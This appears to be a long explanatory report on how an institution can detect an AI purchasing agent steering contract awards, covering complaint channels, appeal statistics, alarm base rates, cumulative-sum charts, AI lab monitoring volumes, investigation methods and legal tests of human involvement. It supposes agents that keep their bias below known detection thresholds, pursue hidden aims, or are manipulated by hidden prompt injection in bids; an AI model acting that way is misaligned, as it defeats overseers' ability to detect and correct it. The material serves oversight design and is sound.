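When a losing bidder telephones to ask about an award, the official who signed it may realise that she cannot explain it. She can open the file and compare the memo with the bids, so she is well placed to find the problem. But reporting it means admitting that she signed something she did not understand, and few officials will do that unless the office promises not to punish them.

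Losing bidders know their own bids better than anyone, and they have a reason to complain. In the drifting purchasing office, the agent scores any figure it cannot extract as zero. If the office sends losing bidders their component scores, a bidder that promised delivery in ten days could see its zero for delivery time and find within a week an error that officials had missed for a year. A letter with only the total score would not reveal the error. Bidders also complain about sound awards, so the office should pay more attention to the content of complaints than to their number.

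Rejected applicants and people under investigation usually know little beyond their own case. A restaurant owner knows that an inspector came, but not how many similar restaurants the agent passed over. They can see a pattern only if they find one another, so the institution needs someone to read all the complaints together. Three complaints in two months about missing delivery figures deserve a check, even if each one alone looks like resentment.

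### Red flags when the insider is not a person

Investigators also watch for changes in how people live and behave. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural red flag. The most common was living beyond their means (39%), followed by financial difficulties (29%). In corruption cases, 29% of fraudsters were unusually close to a supplier or customer. Some fraudsters refuse to take holidays because a replacement might discover the scheme. Refusing holidays was not among the eight most common signs, but it was among those associated with the longest-running frauds. The survey has no comparison group, and many honest employees also have money troubles, so it cannot show how well any of these signs distinguishes fraudsters from honest employees.

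The office could look for decisions that nobody can explain, because common signs of employee fraud, such as spending beyond a salary or refusing holidays, don't apply to an AI agent. Each month, it could pick 20 awards at random and ask the officials who signed them why the runner-up lost, without letting them look at the memo. If they could explain 18 of 20 before the office installed the agent and can now explain 9, they are probably no longer making the choices themselves. The office needs the earlier figure because people also forget the reasons for decisions they made alone.

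Another sign is work that stops when the agent is down. An outage resembles a compulsory holiday, because somebody else has to do the agent's job. The office makes about ten awards each working day. If officials still make six or seven a day during a two-day outage, they can do the work without the agent. If they make none, they depend on it, though dependence alone is not steering. The office would learn little from who wins during the outage, because a supplier with a 20% share would win about 4 of 20 awards and one with a 26% share about 5.

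### Appeals as a measurement

An appeal gives the institution a second judgement on a decision, often from someone who did not make the first one. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision. A rising rate could mean that an agent is making more mistakes, but it covers only the decisions that people appeal.

Appeal records can leave out most denials, as American health insurance shows. Medicare Advantage is a privately run alternative to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment that year. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded.

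The successful appeals amount to only about 9% of all denials, so they don't show that four in five denials were wrong. Nobody tested the 88.5% that went unappealed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. Even 9% may be too high, because some appeals may succeed when a doctor sends a missing document whose contents the insurer could not have known.

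Comparisons over time can mislead too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 67% for 2025. That figure comes from a different dataset, so it does not show that insurers improved. Insurers denied 12% of standard requests in this dataset, compared with a denial rate of 7.7% in the first.

An agent could also double its errors without changing the overturn rate. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly rejects 100 people in one year. Forty of them appeal and win, and ten other people appeal and lose, so the overturn rate is 80%. The next year, the agent wrongly rejects 200 people but writes vaguer rejection letters, and again only 40 of them appeal and win. If ten others again appeal and lose, the agency sees the same 50 appeals and the same 80% overturn rate.

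The agency could detect the change by reviewing 200 randomly chosen unappealed rejections from each year. It would expect to find about 13 wrong ones in the first year and 34 in the second.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that predicts how much care someone will need after leaving hospital. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the program in place of medical professionals to cut off payment for care. It also alleges that the company set a target of keeping stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted length, disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions, and knew the program had a 90% error rate.

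That 90% is an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The plaintiffs claim the rate is above 90% "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without first-hand knowledge. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure from a KFF study of a different kind of insurance. If both numbers applied to nH Predict, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials on appeal, so the true error rate could be very low or very high.

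UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, objects that the 90% figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

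The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it used the program, who oversaw it and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. By early September, the court had not certified the case as a class action. In May, the magistrate judge had set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*), but in September she began extending earlier deadlines.

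The March order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and its developer, naviHealth, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at once, either the program or naviHealth's other practices could have caused the increase. UnitedHealth presented evidence that naviHealth uses the program for skilled nursing facilities but not for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, so an analyst could compare denial rates across them. A rise only in the nursing facilities would point to the program, while an equal rise in all three would make naviHealth's other practices a likelier cause.

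Even if the plaintiffs are right, this would probably not be steering, because managers who set a 1% target would have known how much the program affected decisions, as Cigna's executives did with PXDX.

### What public records show outsiders

Journalists and watchdog groups usually have neither the agent's logs nor the appeal files. Bollinger and colleagues list four signs of Institutional Compromise that such outsiders could look for.

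| Sign | Where an outsider could look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer suppliers win the contracts | Award notices | Some suppliers closed or raised their prices |
| Spending departs from stated strategy | Budgets and published plans | An emergency changed the priorities |
| Contract changes widen the AI system's scope | Amendments to the vendor's contract | Officials tested the system and chose to extend it |
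| Public language moves from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven" | Press releases and annual reports | The press office wanted to sound modern |

They rate procurement and budget records high for feasibility but only medium for detection value. The change in language seems the weakest of the four signs, because an institution can rewrite its press releases without changing how it makes decisions. Contract changes are better evidence that the system's role is growing, but they show only what somebody at the institution agreed to. An outsider would not see permissions that the agent gained without a recorded decision.

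Published totals can also hide how far a drift has gone. In the purchasing office's slow drift, the long-standing supplier's share of awards reaches 26% by the end of the year but averages only about 23% over the year. A journalist reading the annual figures would see that the supplier won roughly 560 awards, up from 480 the year before. An increase that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but it could easily look like ordinary business.

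Bollinger and colleagues call open-source methods "complementary, not primary". They think these methods alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing traces are private. Outsiders can see even less when an institution runs an agent on its own computers instead of a cloud service. They can still find anomalies and build a case for regulators to get access to the private records. Getting access can be slow. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the two sides were still arguing over which records UnitedHealth had to produce more than two years after the first complaint.

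### A reporting channel that the agent does not handle

ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months and cost a median of $100,000 in organisations with a formal reporting channel, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those without one. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that set one up may also have better auditors. Among people who used a formal channel, 46% used a web form, 34% email and 23% the telephone, so it makes sense to offer all three. Those who reported to someone directly most often chose their supervisor. In the purchasing office, that supervisor may have bought the agent, so officials should also be able to go straight to the internal auditor.

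The agent should not sort or summarise these reports. If it handles the office's email, it could file a complaint as general correspondence. It could also shorten "you scored our delivery time as zero" to "bidder disagrees with the result", removing the detail that would have revealed the error. A person should read the original messages in a mailbox that the agent's account cannot open. This need not take long. If each of the 200 monthly awards leaves four losing bidders and 1% of them complain, the office receives eight complaints a month. Every few months, the auditor could send ten test complaints through the public web form and check that all ten arrive complete.

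The office should ask on the complaint form whether the person thinks AI was involved in the decision, and why, with "don't know" as an option. Many people will guess, and news stories about AI may make them suspect it more often, so the office should use its own records to note which version of the agent handled the case and at which steps. If complaints about one branch rise from 8 a month to 20 after an update, while complaints about a similar branch that kept the old version stay at 8, someone should reread the cases behind the complaints. The office should also explain in the decision letter what the agent did, so that a bidder who finds a zero in its scores knows to ask whether a person read the bid.

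## How many alarms would be false

A cluster of complaints or a run of very quick signatures is more likely in an office whose agent is steering awards, but both also happen in offices where nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are false depends on how good the indicators are and how common steering is.

### The base rate

Suppose the agent steers 24 of the purchasing office's 2,400 awards a year. The base rate, the share of all awards that are steered, is then 1%. The office's detector flags 90% of steered awards and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a year it raises about 22 true alarms and 119 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are true.

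Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates:

*P*(steered | alarm) = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The last two rows of the table apply the rule to a regulator that tests 1,000 offices, one of which has an agent steering its awards.

| What the detector judges | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
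|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 awards, 24 steered | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| The same awards | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| The same awards | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 1,000 offices, one affected | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| The same offices | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |

Nearly all the alarms come from the 2,376 sound awards, so catching every steered award barely improves the result, while cutting the false alarm rate helps far more.

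The computer security paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. For several detectors that researchers had tested, between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would have been real in this scenario.

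Axelsson also drew on studies of power stations and paper mills, which suggested that operators lose trust in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Something similar happens when people supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, describes employees approving commands before a coding agent runs them. The company thought this review was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because employees almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful.

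Whether 15% is good enough depends on how long each check takes. If a full comparison of bids takes three hours, the office would spend about 420 hours a year on its 140 alarms, or roughly 20 hours for each steered award it flagged. That may be worthwhile for large contracts, but it would be a poor use of time for office supplies.

### Totals instead of single awards

An office can avoid much of this problem by checking whether the agent favours a supplier. If it finds that the agent does, it may not need to know which awards the agent steered.

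If the agent adds three marks to every bid from the long-standing supplier, and a second scorer's marks normally differ from a fair score with a standard deviation of five, a rule that flags 5% of fair scores would catch only about 15% of the inflated ones. The bias is easier to detect in an average over many bids, because the random differences tend to cancel out while the bias remains. Over 100 bids, the average difference has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a bias of three marks is six standard deviations from zero.

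Awards can be added up in the same way, without a second scorer, but the total again hides any steering that cancels out.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The office can update the evidence every month with a cumulative-sum chart, which factories use to detect when a machine has drifted. If it waits a year to compare totals, the agent may have redirected many awards by then.

With 200 awards a month, a supplier's 20% share has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. That is between five and six awards. Each month, the office works out how many standard deviations the supplier's wins are above the usual 40. It subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the office sets it to zero. If it rises above a threshold of 5, the chart signals an alarm. *Formulas for Cumulative Sums* writes the rule as:

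*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the running total after month *t*, *z*ₜ is that month's result in standard deviations and *k* is the allowance. The floor at zero prevents a few poor months for the supplier from hiding a later rise. Here is how the chart might run after the supplier's true share rises to 23%:

| Month | Awards won | Standard deviations above 40 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
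| 1 | 44 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 47 | 1.24 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.88 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 48 | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 43 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| 8 | 50 | 1.77 | 4.30 |
| 9 | 48 | 1.41 | 5.21 |

No single month looks remarkable. An office that waited for one month to reach three standard deviations would typically wait two or three years.

The allowance determines which size of shift the chart detects fastest. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best allowance is half the shift the user wants to detect. A rise from 20% to 23% is slightly more than one standard deviation, so an allowance of 0.5 is about right, and the chart flags such a rise after nine or ten months on average. It would take about as long to flag the slow drift described at the beginning, in which the share grows by half a point a month. By then the share would be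 between 24% and 25%.

Confirming a 3-point effect by withholding recommendations at random would take more than two years. The chart is faster, but it shows only that the supplier's share has changed, and a price cut would change it too.

If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 940 months (78 years) on average, but the actual waits vary widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that such waits roughly follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about as large as its mean. A new chart therefore has roughly a 1% chance of a false alarm in any given year, including the first.

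### When the assumptions fail

These figures depend on three assumptions, any of which can easily be wrong: each award is independent of the others, demand is stable, and the supplier's usual share is 20%.

If the office buys in batches of four related orders, and each batch goes to one supplier, its 200 awards reflect only 50 decisions. The true standard deviation is then 5.7 points. A chart that used 2.8 would give a false alarm about every 27 months instead of every 940. To avoid this, the office could count batches instead of awards, or estimate the standard deviation from how much the share varied before it started using the agent.

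An error in the usual share can also cause more false alarms. If the true share were 21%, the chart would give a false alarm about every six years. An office that estimates the share from a year of past awards could easily be wrong by one percentage point, because chance alone gives that estimate a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Seasonal demand is easier to handle. A heater supplier will win more awards each autumn, so the office should compare October with earlier Octobers, or chart only the supplier's share of heating orders.

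### Watching many suppliers

The office doesn't know in advance which supplier an agent might favour, so it may want a chart for each one. With 50 charts, the average time between false alarms falls from 940 months to about 19, and the chance of at least one in a year is about half. If the office also tracks three other measures for each supplier, it will have 200 charts and a false alarm about every five months.

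In practice, false alarms would probably be more frequent. The 940-month figure assumes a bell curve, which fits a supplier that wins 40 awards a month reasonably well. With 50 suppliers, the average is only four awards a month, and unusually good months are more common than the bell curve predicts.

Raising the threshold from 5 to about 8.9 would restore the old rate of one false alarm in 940 months across all 50 charts, but the office would then take about 16 months, instead of nine or ten, to notice the long-standing supplier's rise to 23%. The office can keep the lower threshold for the few suppliers it has a specific reason to watch, provided it chooses them before looking at the results.

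### Combining indicators

When steering is rare, a single alarm is usually weak evidence of it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times to address this problem.

One reason to wait is that further evidence may arrive. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears when there is steering divided by how often it appears when there is none. The detector above has a ratio of 90% to 5%, or 18. If the indicators are independent within steered offices and within sound ones, the office can multiply their ratios:

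odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

If one office in 1,000 is affected, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 999. One alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the probability of steering to 1.8%. A second such alarm raises it to 24%, and a third to 85%.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. This detector would raise no alarm for a steered office 10% of the time and for a sound office 95% of the time, a ratio of about 0.11. If two indicators raise alarms and a third does not, the probability of steering is therefore only about 3%. If the office multiplied only the ratios for the alarms, it would estimate 24%.

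The calculation is badly wrong when indicators share a cause. Suppose that in one month officials start signing faster, the long-standing supplier wins more awards and the wording of the memos changes. A new model version could cause all three without steering anything, by writing shorter memos in a different style and reading some bids more accurately than the old version did. If the three signs almost always arrive together in sound offices, the chance of seeing all three there is close to 5%, whereas multiplying would put it at about one in 8,000. The second and third signs then add almost no evidence, and the probability of steering stays below 2%.

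The office can't dismiss the signs just because an update explains them, since the steering may have begun with that update. It could count everything that changes within days of an update as one indicator. Better still, it could ask how often the same signs appeared in other offices that installed the same version.

The ratios are partly guesses. An office can use its older records to measure how often an indicator appears without an agent. But it cannot measure how often the indicator appears during steering without confirmed cases, and planted cases cover only the kinds of steering that someone thought to plant.

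### How many alerts real monitors produce

AI companies that monitor their own agents have faced these problems on a much larger scale. In February, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agents carried out for most employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a tool summarised the rest. A researcher reviewed the summaries and read about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 alerts.

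Neither the supervisor nor the employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the catastrophic outcomes Anthropic was assessing. For that purpose, nearly all the alerts were false, though some may have revealed less serious problems. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but the company had not tested the filter that came after it, which may remove some true alarms along with most of the false ones.

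By April the system had changed. Anthropic reported that its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic they checked, that a second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and that people read about 50 cases a week. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same weekly figure for August.

Companies can also limit alerts by checking fewer cases, but then they miss more. The sampling rates in August ranged from 100% for one kind of traffic to 0.02% for another. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor checked 0.2% of a purchasing agent's cases, and the agent altered 12 awards a month, the monitor would have a 25% chance of checking at least one altered case in a year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this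 monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

OpenAI's monitor appears to raise alerts much less often. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months it covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The average is fewer than 50 alerts a week, close to the number that Anthropic's researchers read. The rates are not comparable, because the two companies may set very different thresholds for an alert.

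Searches for past incidents can be even less efficient. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts that Anthropic had Claude review contained only four serious incidents.

Anti-money-laundering teams have used automated alerts for longer, but their published figures often don't show how many alerts were false. In one set of figures from the consultancy EY, transaction monitoring led to almost 4,500 of the more than 15,000 suspicious activity reports filed in 2024. That gives the share of reports that began as alerts, but judging a detector requires the share of alerts that became reports, and then the share of those reports that uncovered a crime.

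A purchasing office that makes 200 awards a month has far fewer cases to deal with. If a monitor flagged 1% of them, the office would get two alerts a month and could investigate both properly. But 200 awards a month may be too few to reveal a small bias.

### The smallest bias an office could detect

The smallest lasting rise in a supplier's share that an office has a good chance of detecting is roughly:

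smallest rise = 2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

The smallest change in a share of awards that an office can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the usual share and *n* is the number of awards. The factor of 2.8 keeps false alarms to 5% and gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. For a 20% share and a year of 2,400 awards, the smallest detectable change is about 2.3 percentage points, or 55 awards. If the office has to estimate the usual share from the year before, it rises to 3.2 points, or 78 awards.

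Smaller biases would usually go unnoticed. If all 24 steered awards in the first example went to the long-standing supplier, its share would rise by one percentage point, and a test at the end of the year would miss this about three times in four.

At an average of $50,000 an award, 55 awards are worth $2.75 million out of annual spending of $120 million. If the supplier's offers were 5% worse value than the rival bids, the office would lose only about $140,000. But an agent that favoured the supplier only on large contracts could move much more money with the same number of awards.

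The office can also chart the supplier's share of spending, although a few large contracts make that share fluctuate. If the standard deviation of contract values is twice their average, the smallest rise the office can detect is about 5 percentage points, or $6 million a year.

Steering can also be spread over many suppliers. Suppose an office has 50 equal suppliers that each win 48 awards a year, and its agent prefers the smoother writing of 25 of them. If the agent moves 120 awards a year to them, each gains about five. Chance alone moves a supplier's yearly total by about seven, so a separate chart for each supplier would probably reveal little. The combined total for the 25 would rise from 1,200 awards to 1,320, an increase of almost five standard deviations, but the office would see this only if it thought to group suppliers by writing style. Trying dozens of groupings afterwards would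 create the same problem as having too many charts.

### An agent that knows the thresholds

These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An agent with information about the thresholds could deliberately keep its effect below them, which would lower the detection rate without changing the false alarm rate. If the detector in the first example caught 10% of steered awards instead of 90%, only 2% of its alarms would be correct, and a month without alarms would be much weaker evidence that no steering had occurred. A threshold would still limit the steering, because the agent could not move a supplier's share much past it without setting off the alarm.

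The office should keep its thresholds and monitoring plans where the agent cannot read them. It can also check some awards at random, choosing them only after the agent has finished its work, so that knowing a threshold does not help the agent avoid the check. If the agent altered 55 awards a year and the office reread a random 5% of all awards, it would have a 94% chance of picking at least one altered award. If the person rereading the bids recognised the problem only half the time, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 75%. The rereading would take about 360 hours a year.

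## From an alarm to a finding about who decided

Suppose the purchasing office's cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm at the end of May. The long-standing supplier usually wins 40 of 200 awards a month, but in the last three months it has won 52, 55 and 52. That is 39 more than usual in total, and the chart's running total has reached 5.4, above the threshold of 5. The office now has to find out why the supplier is winning more often.

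### The first steps

The office should save the evidence before it does anything that might alert a dishonest employee or bidder. It needs copies of the agent's logs, instructions and permissions, and of the bids exactly as they arrived. It also needs access to the model version that scored them, because the vendor can replace the model at any time, and then nobody can rerun the disputed tenders on the old one. Unless its contract gives it rights over the system, the office can only ask the vendor to cooperate. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins advises organisations to negotiate rights to audit or suspend an AI system, and to receive notice when the vendor updates or replaces the model.

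Checking the award records takes a day or two and may end the matter, for instance if a rival has closed. If it doesn't, the office should restrict the agent's authority. The agent could keep filing bids and extracting figures but would stop recommending winners and issuing purchase orders. The office should make this change for every supplier and truthfully call it a review, without mentioning what prompted it. If people knew the reason, an employee using the agent as cover could delete messages, and a bidder could clean up its documents. The investigators should also keep their notes where the agent can't read them.

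Then a second team re-decides a sample of the awards from the original bids, without the agent. Suppose it reviews 80 of the 159 awards that the supplier won and 80 of the 441 that it lost. The team picks another supplier in 28 of the wins and picks this supplier in 4 of the losses. If those rates hold across all 600 awards, the supplier won about 56 that the team would have given to others and lost about 22 that the team would have given to it. The net difference of 34 awards, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 56, could account for most of the 39 extra awards. At three hours a case, the review takes 480 hours, or about three months of one person's time.

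Someone who doesn't depend on the agent should lead the investigation. That excludes the manager who bought the agent, the vendor, and officials who would have to do its work by hand if the office switched it off. An auditor from another branch would be a better choice, as long as she does not use the same model to summarise the logs.

### Seven explanations for one jump

The office may be making better purchases because the agent reads every bid in full. The market may have changed. An employee may be altering the agent's instructions to help the supplier, expecting colleagues to trust the software's ranking. The vendor's model may have a built-in preference, perhaps for the way this supplier writes. The supplier may have used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in its documents, for example in white text on a white page. The office may have specified the goal badly, so that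 the agent follows its instructions but picks suppliers the officials would not want. Or the agent may be pursuing an aim of its own.

Intelligence analysts compare explanations using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. They list all the explanations at the start, check each piece of evidence against every one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This guards against choosing a favourite early and collecting facts that fit it. A fact that fits all seven explanations doesn't help to choose between them.

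| Observation | Tells against |
|---|---|
| The same firms are bidding, at the same prices and on the same terms as last year | A market change |
| The second team often picks someone else | Better buying |
| Wins rose equally under every official, and nobody changed the agent's instructions | An employee using the agent as cover |
| Retyped bids, without any hidden text, get the same scores | A bidder manipulating the agent |
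| Exchanging the suppliers' names and rewriting every bid in one style changes no winners | A built-in preference, or an agent that wants this supplier to win |
| A person who follows the instructions to the letter picks different winners from the agent | A badly specified goal |
| A branch that doesn't use the agent shows the same rise | Nearly everything except a market change |

In this case, the same firms are bidding on the same terms, and the second team's choices are evidence against better buying as the explanation. Retyping the bids, swapping the names and evening out the style barely changes the agent's choices. But the instructions changed in late February, when a manager told the agent to deduct quality marks from incomplete bids. The long-standing supplier attaches every certificate to every bid, while its rivals send theirs on request. A clerk who applies the instructions literally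 picks the same winner as the agent in 25 of the 28 awards where the second team chose a different firm.

The manager might have written the instruction to help the supplier, so the auditor also looks into the manager's dealings with the supplier. The auditor finds two orders that arrived late because of missing certificates, which is why the manager wanted complete bids. When the office removes the instruction and reruns the 600 tenders, the supplier wins 125. The agent had been steering the awards for three months by following the manager's instruction.

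The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent has an aim of its own. An agent that hides its aims could leave almost any pattern in the records, so every test in the table can fail to rule this explanation out, but that failure is not evidence for it. The office should write down beforehand what would count as evidence of a hidden aim, such as false answers to the investigators, or a preference that persists after the office has corrected the instructions and cleaned the documents. If the supplier's wins fall back to normal once a manager deletes one sentence, the office has little reason to suspect a hidden aim.

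More than one explanation can be partly true. If the supplier had also cut its prices in March, the rerun might have left it with 140 wins instead of 125, and the office would have been wrong to treat all 39 extra awards as errors.

### When a score counts as the decision

The investigation explains the jump, but a person who loses out may want to know whether the official who signed the decision really made it. Courts and regulators have several tests for this.

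Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Adding a human signature is not enough to avoid the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines from EU data protection authorities under which human involvement must be "not a token review".

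In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that said its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which told her the score but would not reveal what went into it or how it weighted each element. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency could have treated the score as mere preparation, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have the details.

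Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the ruling rested on a factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". That finding is evidence of how often banks agreed with the score, but not of how much the score changed their decisions.

The test fits AI agents well because the legal duties fall on the organisations that use them, so the agent need not be a legal person. The test could cover an employer whose agent scores applicants if low scores almost always lead to rejection. A company that loses a tender could not use it, since Article 22 protects only individuals. Those individuals also have a right to an explanation. According to Rijo, the court ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure they actually applied, and must submit any trade secrecy claim to a court or regulator instead of using it to refuse an answer.

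The largest recent penalty involved an easier case. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low reviews, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed. According to the regulator, these decisions were fully automated, so it did not have to judge whether an official's review was real.

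### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. UK law uses the same wording for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

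Under the ICO's draft regulatory guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The organisation should record her involvement. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough.

That last requirement matters for the light review described earlier, in which officials examine 20 cases closely and sign the other 180. A purchasing office can reasonably do this, but if an employer did the same with job applicants, the 180 decisions would count as solely automated under the draft guidance, even though someone signed each one. An applicant whom the agent left off the shortlist would have an even stronger claim, because no recruiter considered the application.

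This test uses much the same evidence as the workflow log: which files the reviewer opened, when she signed, and whether she could reject a recommendation without another manager's approval. Like Article 22, the test doesn't require the AI to be a legal person. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the ICO's October warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when an AI system acts autonomously.

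The details of the ICO's guidance may still change. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence of "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful human involvement across organisations.

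The UK safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved, however much the AI influenced that person. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty fills part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education minister ordered a council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate in selecting pupils, so he doubted that the council could finish the selection in time, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock said a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

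Huq proposes extending those steps to the AI system itself, so that an authority relying heavily on an agent would have to ask whether the agent is suitable and reliable. The proposal is not a court ruling, and judges intervene only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. But an authority that kept signing awards after an unexplained alarm would have a harder time defending itself than one that had never had an alarm.

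### Shadow directors and the cat's paw

British company law has long dealt with people who control a company from outside the boardroom. Under *Part 10 A company's directors* of the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose "directions or instructions" the directors are accustomed to follow. Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, explains that this test is hard to meet because the directors must habitually follow the person's directions, not just professional advice, and the person must control at least a "governing majority" of the board.

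The evidence is how the directors behave over time, whatever the minutes record. On the three-member purchasing panel described earlier, an agent that only Ada always followed would not have a governing majority, but one that both Ada and Ben always followed would. Even then, the agent could not be a shadow director, because it is not a person. Its vendor could be one in theory, but would probably argue that it had only given professional advice, or that the directors had been free to ignore it. So the doctrine is more useful to an investigator for thinking about control than for holding anyone liable.

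US employment law has a doctrine, called "cat's paw", for cases where biased advice reaches an unbiased decision-maker. The law firm Littler traces the name to a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to do a job that burns the cat's paw. In the US Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to Vincent Staub's military obligations had persuaded an impartial manager that Staub had broken the terms of a disciplinary warning, and the hospital dismissed him. The court ruled 8–0 for Staub. Under the ruling, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of unlawful hostility, intends to cause the dismissal, and is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of it.

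A court therefore looks at motive, intention and cause, but the first two don't apply well to an AI agent. Mondaq's *How to Avoid Cat's Paw Discrimination Claims* quotes Justice Scalia as saying the employer is at fault because "one of its agents" acted on hostility, but he meant people acting for an employer. If an employee deliberately set up an AI hiring agent to mark down reservists, a court could examine the employee's motive. If the agent had learned to do this in training, there might be no motive to find, and a comparison of selection rates would be better evidence.

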